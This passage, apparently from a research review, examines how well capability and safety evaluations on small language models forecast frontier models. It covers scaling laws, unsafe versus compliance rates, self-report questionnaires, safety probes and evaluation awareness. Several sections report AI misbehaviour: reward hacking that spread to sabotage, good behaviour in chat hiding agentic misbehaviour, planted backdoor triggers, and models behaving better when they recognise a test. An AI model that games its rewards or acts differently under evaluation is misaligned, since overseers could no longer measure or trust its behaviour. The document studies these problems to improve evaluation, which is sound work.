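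These errors are small partly because the task was easier than forecasting an unseen model. Koh and colleagues used the large model's scores at many points in training to fit a curve that predicts those scores from the small model's rBridge value, and they tested the curve on other points from the same run. They acknowledge that the method needs one training run at the target size. It also needs a stronger model to write the reasoning. For a dangerous task that no model can yet do, human experts would have to write the reasoning, and nobody has shown that their text would work as well.

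#### Item Response Scaling Laws

*Item Response Scaling Laws* also used the DataDecide models, with 6,612 checkpoints and 37,682 questions. The researchers estimated the questions' difficulties from models trained on five of the 25 collections, then estimated the ability of models trained on the other 20 from just 50 questions per benchmark. They fitted the IRT model to the probability given to the correct option rather than to right-or-wrong scores. In simulations of the one-parameter model, this method needed only two test-takers to recover the difficulties almost perfectly, compared with at least 64 for right-or-wrong scores. That would greatly ease the shortage of calibration models, although the simulated probabilities came from the same formula as the fitted model, with very little noise added.

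On three of the ten benchmarks, the method predicted the ranking at 1 billion parameters about as well as the usual two-step forecast using the same probabilities. It did better on four and failed on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. The researchers attribute the failures to the questions, which are all about equally difficult and so are poor measures of differences in ability.

The researchers also estimated ability from the easier half of a benchmark and predicted, with small errors, how scores on the harder half would rise with computation. They already knew how hard the harder questions were because other models had answered them. They list this as a limitation because the method, unlike an ordinary scaling law, can't be used on items without earlier results. A builder could therefore use it to predict a frontier model's scores on very hard items only if other models had already answered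 those items.

### Where forecasts fail

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores fell, changed direction, showed no trend, were too noisy to use, or rose too suddenly to extrapolate.

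The same task could also behave differently in two studies. CommonsenseQA changed direction in one and followed a clean curve in another, which used more answer options and a different model architecture. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in one study only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss. The 39% figure therefore depends on the experiments as well as the tasks, and better experiments might raise it. A battery builder still can't assume that an item set will scale well just because a similar one did.

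#### Scores that fall before they rise

Some tasks show *inverse scaling*, where larger models do worse, and some show *U-shaped scaling*, where scores fall and then recover. Researchers described both in 2023. Suppose the yes-or-no questions in a test are worded to hint at the wrong answer. The smallest models answer at random and score 50%, medium-sized ones often follow the hint and score 30%, and large ones usually answer correctly despite it and score 90%. Someone extrapolating from only the small and medium models would forecast a score below 30% for the large ones.

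The standard S-curves used in most forecasts can't represent a change in direction, because they only rise or only fall. In a test of a dangerous capability, the forecast would wrongly show models becoming safer as they get larger.

#### A new mix of data

Models trained on the same data tend to have the same capabilities when they reach the same pre-training loss, even if they differ in size or architecture. Lourie and colleagues consider this pattern reliable enough to build on, but warn that it doesn't hold when the training data changes. The text used to measure the loss can also matter. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two datasets, C4 and RedPajama, and found that the dataset that looked better for a question-answering task changed when they measured loss on computer code instead of web text.

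Koh and colleagues fitted rBridge's curve on one training dataset and used it, without refitting, to predict the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on another. Four of the five predictions were within 1.5 points of the actual scores. The fifth, for CommonsenseQA, was 54.3%, but the model scored 44.6%. The method still ranked the two datasets correctly on all five tests. Frontier developers change their training data from one generation to the next and seldom publish it, so an outside forecaster may not know whether this problem applies.

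Extrapolating a long way is unreliable even when the data stay fixed. In another experiment, Lourie and colleagues compared two designs for the transformer, the standard architecture of language models. One design would eventually overtake the other if each had its own remaining loss, E, but not if they shared the same E. Small models' losses are too far above E to show which assumption is right.

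#### What happens after pre-training

A released model has had further training and often reasons at length before it answers. There is some evidence that forecasts can account for this. Ruan and colleagues predicted the gains that stronger models would get from *chain-of-thought* prompting, which asks for the reasoning before the answer, and from a majority vote over several attempts. The rBridge results after fine-tuning are also encouraging. But these are modest changes, and the fine-tuning was a single pass over the examples. None of this work predicts the gains from months of reinforcement learning on hard problems, which has produced much of the recent progress in reasoning.

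More attempts can change a result as much as a better model can. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 2%, the chance of success is 2% in one try but 87% in 100. An attacker who can tell which attempt worked needs only one success. *Item Response Scaling Laws* predicted how this chance rises with k for 12 models on 120 questions, using 50 samples per question. Its predictions were more accurate than the usual method's for nearly every model and benchmark. The researchers call these results preliminary. They also removed questions with extremely low success rates, which are likely to be the ones that matter most to someone evaluating a dangerous capability.

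### Rankings and thresholds

Most of the successful forecasts are comparisons, and as with shortened batteries, an error that all the candidates share doesn't change their order. But such an error can put a forecast on the wrong side of a threshold. If a forecast for the security battery is ten items too low, a model predicted to pass 128 items will pass 138 and exceed the limit of 135.

A mistake also matters less when ranking options than when deciding whether a score crosses a threshold. A developer who ranks data recipes with 80% accuracy will sometimes pick the worse of two, but the worse one is often nearly as good, and the benefit of choosing well in most cases far outweighs the expense of the experiments.

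Forecasts of actual scores fall between the two. They can be accurate to within a point or two when the data stay the same, scores on the test have scaled smoothly so far, and the target model is perhaps ten times larger than the models used to make the forecast. Outside those conditions the errors are hard to bound. AISI's cyber trend looked stable until two new models exceeded it, which suggests that a good fit to past models isn't enough. For an untested model, a forecast near or above 135 is a good reason to prepare safeguards and schedule tests early, but a forecast of 120 doesn't justify skipping the tests.

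## Behaviour evaluations whose meaning changes with capability

A forecast of 128 passes on the security battery is fairly easy to interpret, because a model needs skill to pass a capability item. The 50 behaviour items are harder to interpret. As in the pilot, a model that never takes the forbidden shortcut may be obedient or may just be unable to find it. Larger models are usually more capable, so the same number of violations can mean something different for them.

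### Ability and willingness in one score

Suppose a test has 1,000 harmful requests, and a grader marks each response safe or unsafe. A small model understands and can carry out 30% of the requests, and complies with 40% of those. A large model can carry out 95%, and complies with 20% of those.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Requests it can carry out | 300 | 950 |
| Requests it does carry out | 120 | 190 |
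| Unsafe rate | 12% | 19% |
| Compliance with requests it can carry out | 40% | 20% |

The large model has a higher unsafe rate, although it complies half as often. The unsafe rate is the product of ability and willingness, so it is the right measure for estimating how much harmful help users will get. An evaluator who wants to know whether safety training works as well on large models needs the compliance rate instead, because the unsafe rate would give the wrong answer.

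Unsafe rates also extrapolate poorly. The large model can already carry out nearly every request, so a successor that also complies with 20% of requests can't have an unsafe rate above 20%, though an evaluator who saw the rate rise from 12% to 19% might expect about 26%. A tiny model that complies with every request but can carry out only 5% of them has an unsafe rate of 5%, so it would look like the safest model.

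The same problem affects the choice of items. If no pilot model can carry out a request, every response to it counts as safe. A builder may then drop the item because it doesn't distinguish between models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such items from their safety benchmarks, which is reasonable with 192 models of many sizes. A builder who applied the same rule in a pilot with only small models would discard the requests that only a stronger model could fulfil.

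The simplest remedy is to record whether the model refused, tried and failed, or tried and succeeded. A safe-or-unsafe grade merges the first two. Romero and colleagues' propensity items do something similar by including an option that is wrong for an unrelated reason. An evaluator can also estimate ability separately, with harmless tasks that need the same skills or with a version of the model trained not to refuse. Neither estimate is exact, since the harmless task may be easier and the extra training may change what the model can do.

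### What the Gemma-3 result shows

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) reports a pattern similar to the one in the example. Its system writes new test prompts from sources such as a database of documented AI incidents, and a language model judges each response. In Google's Gemma-3 family, the unsafe rate was 6.2% at 1 billion parameters, 8.6% at 4 billion, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. With more than a thousand prompts, the difference between the smallest and largest models is far too large to be chance, though the small drop from 12 to 27 billion could be.

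Deniz and colleagues conclude that the larger models are less safe. That is correct as a description of the models' output, but it doesn't follow that the larger models are more willing to do harm. Suppose the smallest model could carry out 30% of the requests and the largest 95%. Given their unsafe rates, the smallest would have complied with about 21% of the requests it could carry out and the largest with about 15%, so the largest would be better behaved. If both could carry out 95%, the same unsafe rates would imply compliance rates of about 6.5% and 15%, and the largest would be worse.

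The paper's two printed examples also suggest different reasons for the small model's less harmful responses. One prompt asks how to exploit a teammate's fear of letting the team down so that they accept the blame for someone else's mistake. The 27-billion-parameter model opened with a strong disclaimer and then supplied conversation scripts, while the 1-billion-parameter model refused. That looks like a difference in willingness. The other prompt asks how to word a post about an eating disorder so that moderators won't remove it. The large model explained several ways of evading moderation. The small model did not refuse, but it offered only general advice on phrasing, and the judge marked its response safe. In this case, the small model seems to have complied but been unable to give much help.

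Other results in the paper suggest that both explanations are partly true. On harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, the smallest model gave a substantive answer 96.3% of the time and the largest 99.7%, so the smallest refuses slightly more often. On factual questions, the smallest avoided false answers only 46.4% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the largest, so it is also much less capable.

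Greater ability can improve or worsen a behaviour score, depending on the task. In the paper's privacy tests, a response fails if it reveals personal details from a document. When the prompt asked for those details directly, the smallest Gemma-3 model revealed them 53.4% of the time and the largest 90.5%. A weak model may fail to find or copy the right text. When the task was to redact the document, which also takes skill, the smallest model leaked details 91.5% of the time and the 12-billion-parameter model only 23.3%. But the largest leaked them 71.4% of the time, so ability can't be the whole explanation.

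Unsafe rates also don't always rise with size. Five Qwen3.5 models with 4 to 122 billion parameters all had unsafe rates between 0.9% and 1.4%. If a model almost never complies, becoming more able adds almost nothing to its unsafe rate. In the Llama 3 family, the 70-billion-parameter model was less safe than the 8-billion-parameter one, but the trend didn't hold among the smaller models. The Gemma-3 result is evidence about one family, and we couldn't use it to predict the next Gemma model's unsafe rate without knowing how much of the rise came from ability.

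#### Judges and prompts

The measured rate of unsafe responses also depends heavily on the judge. Deniz and colleagues had two safety classifiers grade the same responses from 20 models. On average, one marked 75% of responses safe and the other 96%, partly because the more lenient classifier had no category for harms such as manipulation. The two classifiers ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97, but a safety threshold set with one would be badly wrong with the other.

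In that comparison, the main judge rated Gemma-3-27B safe on only 13.5% of prompts, but the figure in the main results is 85.5%, so the two figures can't describe the same responses. The percentages for each category of harm also suggest that the Gemma-3 models answered a different set of prompts from the other families. On cyber prompts, Gemma-3-27B's unsafe rate of 17.80% corresponds to 21 out of 118, while Llama-3.3-70B's 60.93% corresponds to 92 out of 151. The comparison between Gemma-3 sizes may still be valid, but comparisons between Gemma-3 and other families are doubtful.

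One of their checks is more encouraging for a builder who has to start with small models. While writing the safety prompts, the system filtered out uninformative ones using feedback from three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Deniz and colleagues repeated the process with GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. These models refused far more often, but the two sets of prompts ranked the tested models in almost the same order (Kendall's τ = 0.93, where 1 means identical rankings). Small models may therefore be adequate for this filtering, although models with up to 70 billion parameters helped select the final set.

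### Asking a model about itself

Even a weak model can answer a questionnaire item by choosing a number from 1 to 5, but the number may have little to do with the question. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) separates a trait from *response bias*, the tendency to favour one end of the scale whatever the item says.

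They use items worded in opposite directions. An anxious person tends to agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", while someone in the habit of agreeing will agree with both. If F is the average answer to items of the first kind, R is the average answer to the reversed items, and 3 is the midpoint of the scale, then

trait = 3 + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − 3

A person who answers 4 to an anxiety item and 2 to its reversed version has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that answers 4 to both has a neutral trait score of 3 and a bias of 1. Both would score 4 for anxiety on a questionnaire without reversed items.

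Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 models and compared the results with those of almost 21,000 people. Across the five traits, response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Five of the models gave the same answer to every item. High reliability doesn't rule out response bias, because a model that agrees with everything is perfectly consistent on a questionnaire without reversed items. After adding 24 measures of risk-taking, they could predict a measure's apparent reliability almost entirely from how many of its items had trait and bias pushing the answer in opposite directions.

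Bias also complicates comparisons between models of different sizes. It fell slightly with size among the 46 open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, but not significantly for any trait. The ten proprietary models were less biased, but still more biased than people on some traits. Suppose a model family's true anxiety score is 3 at every size and its bias falls from 1.0 to 0.2 as size increases. Without reversed items, its measured anxiety would fall from 4.0 to 3.2, and a developer might wrongly report that the larger models are calmer.

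The 81% to 90% figure is a share of the differences between models, and developers train most assistants to have a similar helpful manner. If the models really have similar traits, even a modest bias will account for most of the differences between them.

#### Better questions, same gap

Another objection is that human personality traits may be the wrong ones to ask about. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) therefore introduces 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing too much or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five factors, including guardedness and verbosity, all with high reliability (0.93 or higher).

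To see whether the answers matched behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 responses to ordinary prompts. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of them, and three language models rated all 2,500. The human raters and the language model raters agreed moderately about how the 25 models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The 25 models' descriptions of themselves correlated at only 0.09 with the human ratings (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18).

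Guardedness is the most informative case because it had the most reliable human ratings of the five factors, yet the models' self-reports correlated with those ratings at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, though its interval included zero. With 25 models, the estimate for any one factor is imprecise, and the correlation for boldness could be as high as 0.47. But the average correlation across the five factors rules out a questionnaire that works reasonably well overall.

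Contreras also found that self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the language models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A developer who used only language models as raters to save money would have wrongly concluded that the questionnaire worked.

Other research supports these instruments. According to Contreras, Serapio-García and colleagues gave personality inventories to 18 models and prompted them to adopt particular personas. Meyer and colleagues cite reports that inventories yield reliable and valid scores and that the measured personality affects the text a model goes on to write. These findings conflict with the critical ones less than they seem to. If a prompt tells a model to be extremely anxious, the change may be large enough for even a flawed questionnaire to detect, and the model's writing will change as well. A developer comparing an old model with a new one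 needs to detect much smaller differences in default behaviour, which is harder, so rating actual responses is worth the extra effort.

### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

The August 2026 analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues is the largest attempt to find what ratings of actual responses have in common. They estimated each model's position on each of eight benchmarks, then looked for factors that could explain the pattern across the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variation and three explained 77%.

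| Factor | Benchmarks | How responses were graded |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Language-model judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of fixed phrases |

The factors are named after the content of their benchmarks, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that they haven't validated them as constructs. The factors also correspond exactly to the type of grader, as the last column shows. AdvBench and Health-ORSC may group together because both concern harm in context, or because phrase matching makes the same mistakes on both. For example, phrase matching could count a response as a refusal if it opens with an apology and then complies, much like the larger Gemma-3 model's responses. Regrading all eight benchmarks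 with one judge would help show which explanation is right.

They used these results to build three 25-item short forms, one for each factor. On models left out of the calibration, the short form for refusal strictness had 24% less error than 25 random items. The reduction was 15% for truthfulness and only 3% for contextual harm. With about ten items, adaptive selection was more accurate than random selection on several benchmarks. With 50 items, random selection was at least as accurate on five of the eight.

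It is not known whether the short forms work for the strongest models. The tests held out a random quarter of the collection, 20 times over, so the held-out models resembled the ones used for calibration. The collection includes some recent models but none of the 2026 flagships from OpenAI or Anthropic. In a post about the paper, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say future models will need their own calibration and validation.

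Behaviour evaluations carry a slightly different risk from capability tests. A frontier model that refuses about as often as a mid-sized one is nowhere near the ceiling, but the item values may no longer hold for it. Suppose a harmful request is disguised as a passage of fiction. Weak models don't recognise the request, give a useless answer and count as safe. A stronger model recognises it and can either comply or refuse, so an item that was easy only because models misunderstood it becomes hard. Researchers could use the public response data to test this by rebuilding the short forms without the most capable models and then predicting those models' scores.

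### Tests with a known answer

With model organisms, an evaluator can count *hits*, where the test flags a model that has the behaviour, and *false alarms*, where it flags one that doesn't.

These rates determine how informative a clean result is. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models hide some dangerous behaviour, and a test has a 90% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate. It flags 45 of the 50, along with 95 models that don't have the behaviour, so only about a third of the flagged models have it. A clean result is more useful, since it lowers the chance that a model has the behaviour from 5% to 0.6%. If the hit rate on larger models is only 35%, a clean result lowers that chance only to 3.7%.

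Both hit rates come from the prompted model organisms of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. The lower one was for models that were cautious on every item and so looked like ordinary strict models. Comparing each model's refusal level on 40 items with its earlier level caught 84% of them, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of runs in every condition. But a new frontier model has no earlier level to compare with. The samples were also small. A rate of 97% meant 30 of 31 runs, which is compatible with a true hit rate of about 83%.

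#### From planted to unplanted behaviour

A hit rate measured on small model organisms applies to a frontier model only if it also holds for larger models and for behaviour that nobody planted.

Some examples of misbehaviour were not planted. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat to earn rewards in coding tasks. It then misbehaved on six other evaluations, including tests for sabotage, without being trained to. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, it looked well behaved in chat tests but still misbehaved when acting as an agent. A test with an excellent hit rate on planted chat behaviour would have missed the misbehaviour as an agent.

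An evaluator could compare hit rates on planted and unplanted versions of a behaviour in models of the same size. But the known unplanted cases are the ones that some test has already detected. The hit rate on them will probably be too high, because the sample leaves out the cases that every test missed.

The same training recipe can also produce a stronger behaviour in a model of one size than in a model of another. Kaplan cites work by Chua and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on subtly harmful medical advice and found much weaker effects in a model with 8 billion parameters than in one with 32 billion. A test may therefore detect the larger model organism more often because the planted behaviour is stronger, not because the test has improved. The evaluator has to measure the strength of the behaviour at each size by an independent method, then compare hit rates across sizes among models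 where the behaviour is equally strong. Holding back the largest model organism and predicting its hit rate in advance would make this a proper back-test.

#### Known doses of bad advice

Kaplan uses some practices from laboratory measurement to answer a narrower question, whether a model's tendencies have changed after an update or extra training. The method first compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. It then tests models fine-tuned on medical advice, of which a known share, from none to all, is subtly harmful. When the test finds no change, it reports how large a change it could have missed.

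The test covers self-interest, acceptance of human oversight, and compliance with harmful requests. The first two have 30 questions each, and each question is asked in six paraphrases. Kaplan counts each question, not each paraphrase, as an independent observation. If answers to paraphrases of the same question had a similarity of 0.5, 180 answers would be equivalent to only about 51 independent ones under the survey-research formula given earlier.

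In Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the test could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. Harmful advice shifted behaviour much more than correct advice did. An average over all the questions would have hidden the change, because only some of the tendencies were affected.

Qwen3.5-9B can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. They looked worse only at 90%. But measurements of its internal activity changed steadily as the harmful share rose, and so did its answers with reasoning off. A few hundred tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the change. Meaningless text in place of the reasoning also seemed to hide some of it, so the content of the reasoning can't be the full explanation.

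A hit rate is therefore specific to a model in a particular setting. A builder who validated a behaviour test on small models that don't reason could badly overestimate how well it works on a frontier model that does. Kaplan's approach compares each model with an earlier version of itself, so it needs no common scale between small and large models. It is therefore well suited to successive checkpoints of one frontier model, if the model doesn't recognise the test and someone remeasures the smallest detectable change at that size.

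### Predicting how well a safety probe will work

A *safety probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity to detect, for example, harmful requests. It has to be trained afresh for each model, so a developer can't reuse a small model's probe on a large one. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, show that developers can often predict how well the new probe will perform.

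They measure a probe by its error. If the probe sees one harmful and one harmless example, the error is the chance that it ranks them the wrong way round, so guessing gives 0.5. With plenty of training examples, the error follows

E(N) = A/N^α

where N is the number of parameters in billions. For probes that detect false statements in Qwen2.5 models, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22. Each doubling of model size multiplied the error by about 0.86, and it fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. A second formula describes how the error approaches this level as the number of training examples grows, which happens sooner in larger models.

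Wu and Wei tested 20 models from five families on six tasks. For the three families with enough sizes, they fitted the formulas to the smaller models and predicted the error for the next size up. The predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest models in the fit was within 0.02 in 54% of cases. For Qwen2.5 at the largest number of training examples, 7 of 12 predictions were within 0.02 when the fit used three sizes, and 10 of 12 were when it used six.

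This is better evidence than most behaviour evaluations have, since the larger models were left out of the fit. But a prediction error of 0.02 is over a third of the probe's error when that error is 0.056, and the next size up was usually only two or three times larger. Families also differ a lot, with each doubling of parameters multiplying the probe's error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 and by 0.93 in Ministral-3. Over ten doublings, roughly from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the error would fall to 6% of its original value at the Qwen3.5 rate and to 48% at the Ministral-3 rate. A developer therefore needs several smaller models from the same family as the frontier model.

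The tasks also limit what the result can show about dispositions. The examples are pairs of texts that differ in a few words, such as a true and a false statement, or a harmful request and a similar harmless one. Even in the sycophancy task, the researchers wrote the assistant's agreement with the false claim. The probes therefore learn to recognise sycophancy in a text, rather than to recognise that the monitored model is about to flatter a user. The models were also *base models*, which hadn't yet been trained to be assistants. Nobody has shown that the same laws hold for planted behaviour, let alone for behaviour that arose by itself.

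### Small public stand-ins for frontier models

If small models from the same family are useful, outsiders need access to them. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring any company that releases a frontier model to release a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% of the frontier model's parameters, the same training data and a similar architecture, and would learn partly from the frontier model's outputs. They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost less than $100,000.

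Their case depends on the claim that safety methods developed on small models reliably transfer to frontier models. The experiments they cite are about *steering*, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed direction to its internal activity.

| Steering direction found in | Applied to | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen, 1.5 billion; Llama, 3 billion | A planted trigger that had worked nearly every time worked less than 5% of the time |
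| Llama 3, 1 or 3 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion | Same effect as directions found in the larger model |
| GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | Toxicity fell by 20–25%, as in the smaller model |

These are good results, but the largest jump is eightfold, from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, whereas the proposed analogs would be 20 to 200 times smaller than the frontier model. Upadhyay and colleagues also cite a strong similarity in how models with 1 to 70 billion parameters represent individual tokens. This similarity makes wider transfer more plausible, but it isn't a test of a safety method.

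Steering also relies on fewer assumptions than a behaviour test does. A direction can suppress a planted trigger in both models even if their other dispositions differ completely. Inferring the frontier model's unsafe rate from the analog's requires both ability and willingness to match, and the analog is less able by design. Its unsafe rate could be 12% where the frontier model's is 19%, or the reverse.

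Analogs would still be valuable because they are trained on the same data as the frontier model, which removes one of the main differences between that model and the unrelated small models that outsiders use now. A developer could also run the same behaviour tests on the analog and the frontier model and publish the comparison to show how far results carry over.

### Rerunning old safety evaluations

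Another way to check whether a published behaviour test still works is to rerun it on newer models. The study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues is in effect a large rerun, since it includes benchmarks from 2022 and 2023 and models from 2026. Its item-level results can show which old items still distinguish new models from one another.

Many widely used safety tests no longer distinguish well between models. Deniz and colleagues report that average scores have reached 97.5% in one collection of these tests and at least 99% in another. In the collection they used as a baseline, the safety scores of 14 models were within 14 points of one another, but on new prompts the gap was almost 48 points. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4, Gemini 3 and Llama-3.3-70B all scored at least 93% on the old tests and below 70% on the new ones. Part of that drop is by design, because the system behind the new tests favours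 prompts that models tend to fail. The drop doesn't show that the models had memorised the old prompts.

The change in ranking is harder to dismiss. The old safety score had almost no correlation with the new one (τ = −0.02). The old score was an average of seven tests of whether a model refuses and two tests for harmful language in its output, and the two kinds of test ranked the models quite differently. Using only the seven refusal tests raised the correlation to 0.67. An old evaluation may therefore be worth rerunning even if its overall score is not very informative.

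Rerunning an experiment on other models can show whether a finding was peculiar to the original ones. In a study by Betley and colleagues, fine-tuning a model to write insecure code made it misbehave on unrelated questions. Kaplan reports that when Dickson repeated the experiment on nine open models, only 0.68% of answers were misaligned, against 0.07% without the fine-tuning. The rate doubled when the prompt asked for answers in a structured format. Qwen 2.5 models had resisted training on insecure code in the original study, but training on harmful medical advice later made one of them misaligned. A failed rerun may therefore mean that the new model is safer, or that it needs a different prompt or a different kind of training to show the same problem.

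An evaluator who reruns an old test on a new model should also retest some of the old models, since a provider may have changed them without changing their names. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one model disagreed with its own answers from two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, compared with the roughly 2% expected from repeated runs. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. If evaluators compare the new model's score only with the old model's published score, such a change will look like a difference between generations.

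## When larger models recognise the test, exploit its scoring or exceed its grader

A test validated on a weak model may not work the same way on a stronger one. The stronger model may recognise the scenario as a test, collect the points without doing the task, or write answers that the grader can't judge. Weak models do these things less often, so a builder who checks a battery only on them may miss these problems.

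### Does evaluation awareness rise with size?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) report that it scales with model size as a power law across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. This would let developers forecast it in larger models.

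They measured it with probes similar to Wu and Wei's safety probes. They ran 203 pairs of prompts through each model, with one prompt in each pair suggesting a test and the other suggesting ordinary use. At every layer, they subtracted the average activity for the ordinary-use prompts from the average for the test prompts. The difference is a direction, and a new prompt's score is how far its activity lies along that direction. They then scored 400 other prompts and computed the AUROC, the chance that a random test prompt scores higher than a random ordinary-use prompt. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. For each model, they kept the layer with the best result.

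The evidence for a power law is thin. The paper names only ten models in the four families it plots, so the count of 15 seems to include the Qwen 2.5 models, which it left out of the main analysis as anomalous. The signal didn't rise with size in those models. Of the families it kept, only Gemma-3 has more than two sizes. Keeping only each model's best layer also gives larger models a slight advantage, because they have more layers to choose from. The result for GPT-OSS-20B was much higher with the default conversation format than with two alternatives.

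Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, applied a similar method to 11 models, with more sizes per family. Manek also asked each model directly whether each of the 400 prompts came from a test or from real use.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Probe AUROC | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 56.0% |
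| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.694 | 51.5% |

Neither measure rises steadily with size. With 400 prompts, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024, so the difference between the two largest Qwen models could be chance. The fall across the Gemma 2 models is too large to be chance. The two measures can also differ for the same model. The smallest Llama model has the strongest internal signal, yet it did no better than guessing when asked and gave a usable answer only 60% of the time.

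Manek tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 rather than the Gemma-3 and Llama 3.1 models that Chaudhary and colleagues plotted, so Manek's results don't rule out a rise in those models. But both studies found no steady rise in Qwen 2.5, which is enough to reject a law that covers all families. Manek's largest model has 32 billion parameters, so this work doesn't show what happens at the frontier.

#### Tests or test formats?

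A probe may also detect a prompt's format rather than whether it is a test, because test prompts tend to look like benchmark questions and deployment prompts tend to look like chat. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, March 2026) separated format from purpose by rewriting real user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The table shows how often probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified each type of prompt as a test.

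| Probe trained on | Benchmark questions | Conversational test prompts | User requests | User requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four types | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The probe trained in the usual way had learned to detect the benchmark layout. Rewriting user requests in a formal academic tone, without that layout, had almost no effect.

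The second probe did much better, which suggests that the model also represents something beyond layout. But both kinds of user request came from one collection of chats, while the test prompts came from other datasets, so the second probe could have learned what people in that collection ask about. Devbunova claims only that the standard probes can't isolate evaluation awareness, not that models lack it.

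Chaudhary and colleagues used a different kind of probe and different prompts, so Devbunova's result doesn't refute theirs. But it suggests that any rise they found could have occurred because larger models represent a prompt's layout more distinctly. Manek found that the signal peaks in the first few layers of the two largest Qwen models, which may fit this explanation, since layout is available early. Manek tentatively favours the explanation that larger models grasp the overall context sooner.

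### From recognition to changed behaviour

None of these studies measured whether a model acts differently when it recognises a test. A probe shows that information is present in the network, and a direct question shows whether the model can report it, but neither shows that the model uses it when deciding what to do.

The evidence that strong models can recognise tests is better than the evidence that recognition grows smoothly with size. Devbunova cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which the best models distinguished test transcripts from real ones with an AUROC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for humans. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR expected that such a model could identify a METR task fairly easily. More recently, Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's report on those models, in which OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra showed more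 signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

If models behave better when they recognise a test, behaviour scores can improve from one generation to the next without any change in the behaviour users see. Suppose two models both break a rule in 20% of the situations they take to be real and 2% of those they recognise as tests. The weaker model recognises 60% of the test items, so its measured rate of rule-breaking is 9.2%. The stronger one recognises 95%, so its measured rate is only 2.9%, although both models would break the rule equally often in use.

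#### Answers that make a good impression

Questionnaires provide some direct evidence that answers change in this way. *Socially desirable responding* is the human habit of giving answers that make a good impression. *Large Language Models Display Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Big Five Personality Surveys* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) varied how many personality questions a model saw at once. Seeing more questions makes it easier to infer that they form a personality test. With more questions, the models' answers moved towards the desirable end of each trait, such as more extraverted and less anxious. GPT-4's answers moved by 1.20 standard deviations of human scores and Llama 3's by 0.98.

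The bias appeared larger in more recent models. This is some evidence that it grows with capability, but the models in the study differed in much more than capability, and all are now old.

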